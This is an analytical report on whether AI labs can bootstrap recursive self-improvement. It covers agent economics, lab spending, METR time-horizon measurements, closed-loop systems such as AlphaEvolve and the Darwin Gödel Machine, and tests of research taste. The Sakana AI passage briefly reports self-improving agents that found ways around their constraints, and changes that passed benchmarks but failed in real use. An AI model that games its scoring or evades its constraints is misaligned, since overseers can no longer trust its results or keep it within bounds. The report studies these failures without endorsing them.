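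For coding, the main question is how much more work an engineer gets done with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) discusses estimates that vary widely. The table applies four of them to the engineer who costs $1,000 a day and uses $250 of tokens. It values extra work at what the employer would otherwise have paid for it.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up in coding | Extra work per day | Gain or loss after tokens |
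|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a research group that tests AI agents: low figure | 1.04 times | $40 | −$210 |
| METR: high figure | 1.2 times | $200 | −$50 |
| Kokotajlo's own median | 2 times | $1,000 | +$750 |
| Average in Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times | $3,000 | +$2,750 |

This customer would lose money on METR's figures and gain a lot on the others. METR thinks its results are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may overestimate the effect of their company's product. The calculation also favors the agents by assuming that engineers spend the whole day coding and that all the extra code is useful.

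The main evidence that customers' gains lag behind their spending is that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while METR's study, published in February 2026, found gains of 4% to 20%. This is suggestive, but the study came before most of that spending and before the newest models. Spending may also be rising before the benefit does because businesses are paying to learn how to use agents, expecting larger gains later, or because they fear that competitors will pull ahead.

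Customers' willingness to keep paying is some evidence on the other side. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, yet total usage has kept rising. But a department can renew a contract without measuring whether the tool saves money. Anthropic is also moving large customers to multi-year deals with minimum payments, which will make continued spending weaker evidence of satisfaction.

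### How sales and training reinforce each other

The companies' incentives matter more to the bootstrap argument than their customers' gains. As long as customers pay for coding agents, the revenue funds improvements to them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models, about four times what it spent on serving its customers. Some of that computing power goes into reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Better agents then complete longer tasks, so customers buy more tokens, and the extra revenue pays for more training.

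Anthropic has also made promises that it can keep only if sales continue to grow. By November 2026 it had committed itself to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and it expects about half to come due by the end of 2030. Selling shares would cover only a small part of this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a sale of about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $59 billion at the middle of that range. Most of the rest has to come from customers, who can leave at short notice if a competitor's agent is better.

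These commitments put pressure on Anthropic to improve its models faster than its rivals do, and a good coding agent helps it do that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its competitors. This is one commentator's reading of a document written for investors, who want to hear about growth. Still, it describes a direct commercial motive for using coding agents for AI research, besides the profit from selling them.

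## Why labs turn AI on their own research

A company with a strong coding agent has to divide its chips between running the agent for customers and running it for its own researchers. Each hour of chip time used internally costs the company what a customer would have paid for it. Using that hour for research is an investment, because the company gives up income now in the hope of a better or cheaper model later.

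The return can be large because a company can apply one improvement to everything it runs. A method that gave the same results for 1% less would have saved Anthropic $97 million of the $9.7 billion it spent on future models in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is $600,000 over a 250-day working year, so $97 million would buy a year of agents for about 160 researchers. The agents would earn back their cost if they led one of those researchers to a 1% saving that the company would otherwise have missed.

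Returns diminish as a researcher runs more agents, since the tenth probably tests a weaker idea than the first. At some point, an hour of an agent's work is worth more to a customer than to the company. Sales also pay for the chips, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes the same cycle of sales and investment that Anthropic depends on.

### What OpenAI spends on agents

Agents went from a trivial expense to a major one within a few months. The median OpenAI researcher used $14 of agent time a day in late March, as the investor Tunguz notes, and more than $600 by mid-August. By then one researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 a day. The median rose fourfold from mid-August to October, to about $2,400, which matches the trend Emberson fitted in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Growth this fast cannot last, since six more doublings would take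 the median to about $154,000 a day.

Researchers also increased their use faster than their colleagues did. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use grew to 56 times its earlier level in research, 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

Whether $2,400 a day is a lot depends on what a researcher costs. Pay varies enormously, and OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The table therefore uses three assumed yearly costs, each including benefits and shares, divided by 250 working days.

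| Assumed yearly cost | Cost per day | August median ($600) | October median ($2,400) | August, top tenth ($7,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,000 | 30% | 120% | 350% |
| $1 million | $4,000 | 15% | 60% | 175% |
| $2 million | $8,000 | 7.5% | 30% | 88% |

On the middle assumption, October's agents add 60% to the cost of a researcher. Paying for them is better value than hiring more staff only if a researcher with agents gets more than 1.6 times as much done as one without.

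OpenAI's staff seem to think that agents make them more productive, though not by much. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that is the most the respondent would give up, they value six people with agents as much as ten without, which implies that agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents don't pay for the agents or their colleagues.

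These comparisons use list prices, the prices outside developers pay for direct access to a model. Producing the tokens costs much less. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, spends about 15 cents on producing tokens for each dollar of revenue, $2,400 of agent time would cost it about $360. The lower figure would be the right one if the chips would otherwise stand idle.

In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This suggests that researchers quickly find other work for chips that become available, so an hour of agent time probably costs OpenAI closer to the list price.

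### Competition, scarce researchers and safety

A company that is ahead in AI may be able to use its lead to get further ahead. Zach Mink, who writes for The Rundown AI, points out that the leading companies can use powerful models before anyone else and can afford to run them on a large scale. But the lead compounds only if better agents help the leader improve faster than its rivals. If two companies both triple the efficiency of their methods every year and one starts six months ahead, it will still be six months ahead three years later. If better agents let the leader quadruple its efficiency each year while its rival still triples, the leader's advantage in efficiency grows by a third annually, to about 2.4 times its starting size after three years.

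Companies don't need to be sure that leads compound to automate their research. A company that holds back while its rivals automate risks falling behind for good if leads compound, and only saves some money if they don't. For the same reason, a company has some incentive to use a new model internally before selling it, since rivals can buy access once it is on the market.

Top researchers are also scarce. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a company she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. When one company hires a top researcher, another usually loses one. But if an agent could do even part of the job, a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The work of the best researchers is therefore the most attractive to automate, but they stand out for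 their judgement about what to try, which may be the last part of the job that AI can do.

OpenAI gives safety as another reason. An automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, and could help build defences against dangerous AI. But the same agents can speed up work on capabilities. Whether safety benefits overall depends on how a company divides the agents' time and which kind of research they do better. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume safety work will keep up. A company motivated only by safety would presumably give its agents to its safety teams first. Safety justifies speeding up capabilities work too only if the company expects less careful rivals to develop the same capabilities anyway.

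### What the companies say they are aiming for

OpenAI has been the most specific about its plans. In the autumn of 2025 it set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and by its own measurements it met that deadline. It wants the automated researcher planned for March 2028 to advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI also wrote that having good reasons to automate research does not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

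In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come before institutions were ready for it, according to a summary by The Rundown AI (2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already "a present phenomenon" (quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*). The two statements are compatible because Hubinger was using a much looser definition than Anthropic's official one.

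Outsiders see little of the work. In October, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a new report as "a rare look" at how companies that warn about self-improving AI are working to build it. Competition explains much of the secrecy, because a better training method is worth most while rivals don't know it. OpenAI says it weighs openness against protecting security and proprietary information, but it also thinks the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders know fairly well what OpenAI spends on agents, but they have to trust the company's account of much of what the agents contribute.

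### Companies founded on the idea

Some investors are backing AI self-improvement directly. Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco company, launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding (Brandom, 2026, *What happens when AI starts building itself?*). Its founder, Richard Socher, previously founded the chatbot company You.com and worked on ImageNet, an image collection important to the rise of neural networks. He recruited Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tim Shi, co-founder of the software company Cresta. Another young company, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI before anything else, according to Axios.

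These sums are small for the field, though large for new companies. In six months, Anthropic spent about 15 times Recursive Superintelligence's funding on computing and infrastructure for future models. A newcomer therefore needs self-improvement to work with far less computing power than the leaders have.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, makes this an explicit aim of its RSI Lab. It argues that Japan has strong scientists and engineers but only modest computing power compared with the largest American and Chinese companies, so it has to find methods that learn from fewer trials. The company says that if it succeeds, countries and institutions that could never afford the largest clusters of chips could also build advanced AI.

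Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions, raised its score on a benchmark of real software bugs by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. The company's ShinkaEvolve, a program that searches for better programs, solved hard optimisation problems with only 150 trials. Neither result shows that a company can build a frontier model cheaply. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a language model that somebody else had trained, and testing a short program takes far less compute than testing a change to a large training run. Sakana AI also reports changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints. It regards such failures as the central engineering problem of self-improvement.

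### The argument that ordinary work is worth more

All these companies assume that research is an especially valuable thing to automate. The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a technology that automated all research and development (R&D), and nothing else, would probably raise annual economic growth by at least a few percentage points, but they deny that research would be AI's most valuable use. Their evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes.

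Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of this came from capital deepening, which means that workers had more and better machines and buildings. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after counting the extra labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 of those points to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public R&D, using a 2023 estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens:

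(0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21%

R&D explains about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest of total factor productivity growth. Spending follows a similar pattern. American businesses and other investors put about $5 trillion a year into capital and $1 trillion into private R&D.

Erdil and Barnett then compare R&D with labour in general. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI that can do ordinary jobs would create far more value than AI that does only research. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, they find, it would have only half the effect of labour.

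Their essay also argues that a software intelligence explosion would probably run short of computing power for experiments, and that research takes far more than reasoning. They went through 14 tasks of a medical scientist, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary work. They advise AI companies to concentrate on agents that can browse the internet, operate business software and do routine office work.

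### What the estimate leaves open

Nearly all AI research happens on computers, which makes medical science a poor guide to it. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research could be among the first remote jobs to be automated. AI researchers earn very high salaries, which justify even an expensive agent. The work also requires less reliability than surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. AI companies know the work intimately, have years of internal records to train on, and face little regulation of who may do it.

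Erdil and Barnett's own figures support the salary argument more than they suggest. A 1% increase in labour raises output about 5 times as much as a 1% increase in R&D, but it costs about 20 times as much as a 1% increase in research labour. Per dollar, extra research would then add around four times as much to output. This ratio is very rough, because research also needs equipment and takes years to raise output. It suggests that research is a good use of AI labour while that labour is scarce. It doesn't refute their claim about total value, because ordinary work can absorb far more AI labour than research can.

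Estimates of the gains from automating ordinary work are uncertain too. Erdil and Barnett think it could eventually make the economy grow ten or more times as fast as it does today. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which AI gradually takes over both production and research, and found output only 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration. In their model, the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automation, in offices and laboratories alike.

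Erdil and Barnett's strongest point about incentives is that a company captures little of the value of its own R&D. Other firms copy its discoveries and customers enjoy lower prices, which gives it reason to invest less in research than would be best for society. This is true of much research, but competition can also push companies to invest more. Suppose a slightly better agent lets a company take $1 billion in yearly sales from a rival. Its customers gain only the small difference in quality between the two agents. Growth accounting counts the customers' gain but not the sales that moved between the companies, which may be what the winner cares about most. Governments can have a similar motive, as the forum reply observes, since automated research on chips or weapons could add more to a country's power than to its citizens' income.

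An AI company is also unusually well placed to keep the benefits of its research, because it can apply a new training method to its own chips at once, without building a factory or publishing a patent. Erdil and Barnett say that automating whatever the economy pays most for produces the most value. By the same rule, a company whose largest expense is developing its next model has reason to automate research.

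Events since Erdil and Barnett's essay partly support both sides. AI companies earn most of their money from customers' everyday work, as Erdil and Barnett expected, but they have also brought agents into their own research long before automating most other jobs. Humans still direct those agents, so nobody yet knows whether AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job before it can do most other jobs. The growth figures would weaken premise 1 only if discoveries reached competitors so fast that the company that paid for them gained almost nothing. AI companies work hard to keep their methods secret, which suggests that they expect to gain a good deal from their discoveries.

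## What AI can already do in AI research

The second premise of the bootstrap argument is that AI can do AI research. Agents now do well on many research tasks when a person has set the goal and software can check the result, but they do much worse on the messier tasks that researchers give them day to day. The best models complete about half of the test tasks that would take a person a working week. In OpenAI's own research, agents finish fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

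### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it because benchmark scores reveal little about what a model can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

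1. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
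4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 0.7, the formula gives a success rate of 50% on four-hour tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

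A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

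The human times also come from people who had never seen the project. An employee who knows the code might need much less time, so a two-hour task on METR's scale is closer to two hours of a new hire's work. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. By METR's rule, those would count as hundreds of shorter tasks.

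### Running out of hard tasks

Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, according to Anthropic. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later models improved faster.

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It needs such tasks to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, its estimate depends on a handful of long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,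 adds that the human completion times for the longest tasks are also the most likely to be guesses. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Specialists expected slower progress. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

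The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to the most able people, which the reanalysis did not test.

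Doublings of the task length that AI can handle also don't all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the increase from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 came in the easier range, below 30 minutes. The growth since then is more impressive because each doubling has required a real gain in ability.

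### Speeding up a training script

Anthropic has a narrower test that is closer to its own research, and repeats it for every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed up the code as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

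Counting doublings gives a fairer comparison, since speed-ups multiply. The human's result is two doublings and Mythos Preview's is between five and six. The human's result also reflects at most a day's work, and an expert with a month might get much further.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up in real training. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. A program that can be made 52 times as fast was wasting at least 98% of its running time, and a company that pays billions for computing power would not leave that much waste in its main training code. The test still allows a fair comparison between models, and between models and people, because they all started from the same code.

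### A research project with a fixed score

Agents are also good at repeating other people's experiments. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time 15 months later.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a harder test, in which agents had to come up with the experiments themselves. The topic was weak-to-strong supervision, which is about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets it outdo its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

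gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with one another. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, ten times as long as the two researchers if each of them worked 40 hours. The agents used about $18,000 of computing power, while the researchers' time would have cost about $20,000 at $500,000 a year each.

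The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This problem is familiar in AI research, but it is especially serious for agents that can try hundreds of times to raise one score, because they may find a method that works only in the setting where they tested it. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The project is strong evidence that agents can design and run experiments to raise a given score, but much weaker evidence that their findings will improve a company's main models.

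### How agents do on researchers' own tasks

The evaluators picked the tasks in all these tests. OpenAI has instead tracked the outcomes of work that its own researchers give to agents. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
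|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends even more on the type of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. One likely reason is that an agent watching a training run mainly has to notice and report faults, while code for running models has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

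Judging success is difficult because real tasks rarely come with hidden tests. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks with vague goals are probably the hardest to judge, so leaving them out may make agents look better than they are. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. It later changed its method, so the figures in the table aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

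Anthropic, which also uses AI as the judge, reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The higher figure doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's, because the judge is another copy of Claude and Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by how long they would take a person.

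OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents always complete 70% of well-defined tasks and 10% of vague ones. If well-defined tasks rose from 22% of the total to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The bias could also go the other way, since people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder work. OpenAI had noticed earlier in the year that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

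An agent can be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. If a task takes a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, then at a 46% success rate delegation saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.88 hours on average, even if failed attempts are worthless. At 25% it saves only a quarter of an hour. This calculation assumes that a researcher catches the failures and redoes the work. In fully automated research, other agents would have to do both.

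### Why the two measures differ so much

If success falls by the same amount with each doubling of task length, OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 20 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. For the best model on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

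Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. But the 80% comparison probably overstates the gap, because some tasks people delegate are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If these made up 15% of the total, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. The 50% comparison is less sensitive to this problem and still shows a large gap.

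Much of the rest comes from the kind of work involved. METR gives its agents complete instructions and a clear criterion for success, which most jobs lack. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when the scoring covers the whole result rather than just the automatic tests. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI had a similar result when it tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

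Despite its name, OpenAI's RSI Index is one of the tidier tests of skills used in AI research. Scores rose 16 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the index doesn't depend on what researchers choose to delegate, this is better evidence that the models themselves improved than the rise in OpenAI's success rates, though it is weaker evidence of how much real research they can finish.

### Systems that improve AI in a closed loop

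A few experimental systems try to improve AI software repeatedly without waiting for a person between rounds. Each system proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if it scores well enough, and builds on it in the next round. Such a system can find useful improvements without getting better at finding them, so a claim that it is getting better needs separate evidence.

In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. People supply a working program, mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and write a second program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models suggest edits based on earlier versions and their scores. AlphaEvolve runs each new version and keeps the promising ones as starting points for later rounds. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and it sped up an important piece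 of Gemini's training code by 23%.

The faster code cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the original code took up roughly a twentieth of that time. Because engineers had already tuned this code carefully, the result is a better guide than Anthropic's factor of 52 to how much can still be gained in a frontier training run.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has helped to train the next Gemini model. But more efficient training makes that model better at suggesting code edits only if Google uses the saved compute to train it further. Each cycle also takes months, because a new model has to be trained. If each cycle made training 1% more efficient, doubling the efficiency would take about 70 cycles, or more than 17 years at three months each. It would take much less time if AlphaEvolve found many such savings in every cycle.

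The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent that Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of British Columbia, may change its tools and the way it plans its work, but not the language model underneath. The score comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
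2. A language model reads the records of that agent's failures and suggests a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of bugs, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps weaker versions, because a change that lowers the score may make a better version possible later. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produces several solutions and picks the best.

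The developers also tested whether the improved agents were better at making further improvements. When the original agent made all the changes, the final score was lower than when improved agents made them. This is direct evidence of recursion, though on a small scale. Adding a feature to an agent is much like fixing a bug in any other program, so the same skill was useful for both. The language model stayed fixed throughout, which limits how far such a process can go, because better tools help a model use the ability it has but the model doesn't learn from them.

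Two other Sakana AI projects changed how models learn. In LLM-Squared (2024), with researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, a language model wrote formulas for training other models on human preferences. The system trained a model with each formula and showed that model's score to the language model, which then wrote the next formula. The best formula, DiscoPOP, outperformed the existing methods. ShinkaEvolve (2025) found a new version of the penalty that spreads tokens evenly among a network's specialised sub-networks. Both results are algorithmic progress, but neither project used the models it had improved to look for the next improvement.

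These loops work because their tests take seconds or hours, whereas testing a change to a frontier model can take months. In a complete loop, agents would repeatedly train a better language model and then run on it. AlphaEvolve has come closest to this of these systems, but people still wrote its scoring programs, decided which of its results to use, and trained the next Gemini.

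## Whether AI can choose what to research

AlphaEvolve and the other closed loops look for ways to raise a score that a person has chosen. Premise 3 of the bootstrap argument is that AI can also decide what to try, what to drop and what to scale up. Companies seem to have handed over little of this work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no sign that agents were deciding research priorities or budgets inside any of four frontier companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers assign them, but that the company says humans are "still central to AI development".

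Researchers call the missing skill research taste. Suppose Ana and Ben write code equally well, and each has enough computing power for 20 experiments a month. One in ten of Ana's experiments leads to an improvement, compared with one in five of Ben's. After a year, Ana has found 24 improvements and Ben 48. If each improvement makes training 1% more efficient, Ana's compound to a gain of 27% (1.01²⁴ ≈ 1.27) and Ben's to a gain of 61% (1.01⁴⁸ ≈ 1.61). Ana would need twice as much computing power to match him.

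Picking experiments is only part of research taste. Anthropic's description includes choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. A model could be good at some of these and bad at others, so no single test can show whether premise 3 is true.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested the smallest of these decisions, what to do next in an investigation already under way. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's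 was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice had turned out badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Some of those choices were probably sensible but unlucky, so an equally skilled colleague would also have had a good chance of winning more than half the comparisons. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

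The two results together give a rough idea of how the models would do on a normal mixture of moments. If researchers choose badly 30% of the time, a model with these win rates would beat them in about a third of cases:

(0.3 × 64%) + (0.7 × 20%) ≈ 33%

To win half the time, the model would need researchers who chose badly in about 68% of cases.

Both results are harder to interpret because the judge saw how the researcher's choice had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so no failure could count against it. This probably helped the models on the detours and hurt them on the strong moments, where the researcher's choice had worked. The judge may also rate ideas more highly when they resemble its own, although the 20% result shows that it didn't simply favour Claude. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, since both come from the same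 moments. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points.

One way to avoid judging untested suggestions is to have models choose between options that have both been tried. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, built such a test from records of agents working on software and machine-learning tasks. They looked for forks, where two attempts at the same task went in different directions and one ended better, or where a single agent gave up on one approach and succeeded with another. They then hid everything after the fork and asked 14 models to pick the better direction. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better direction with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7% on average across the engineering and research questions.

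The models' average score was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the fork, but 21.0% when it took substantial further work to see which direction was better. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest did not help, changing its score by −0.2 points. Pan and colleagues think this is probably because the evidence needed to choose wasn't available yet. If so, many people would have guessed badly at these forks too, and the sensible response would have been to try both directions for a while.

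### Shadow evaluations

A research project requires hundreds of such decisions, and the early ones limit what the later ones can achieve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could manage a whole project. In what the paper calls a shadow evaluation, an agent was given the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

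They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first paper's question was whether a chatbot's personality can be broken into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The second's was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credits for running experiments. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

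The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with, but problems began when an idea met its first difficulty.

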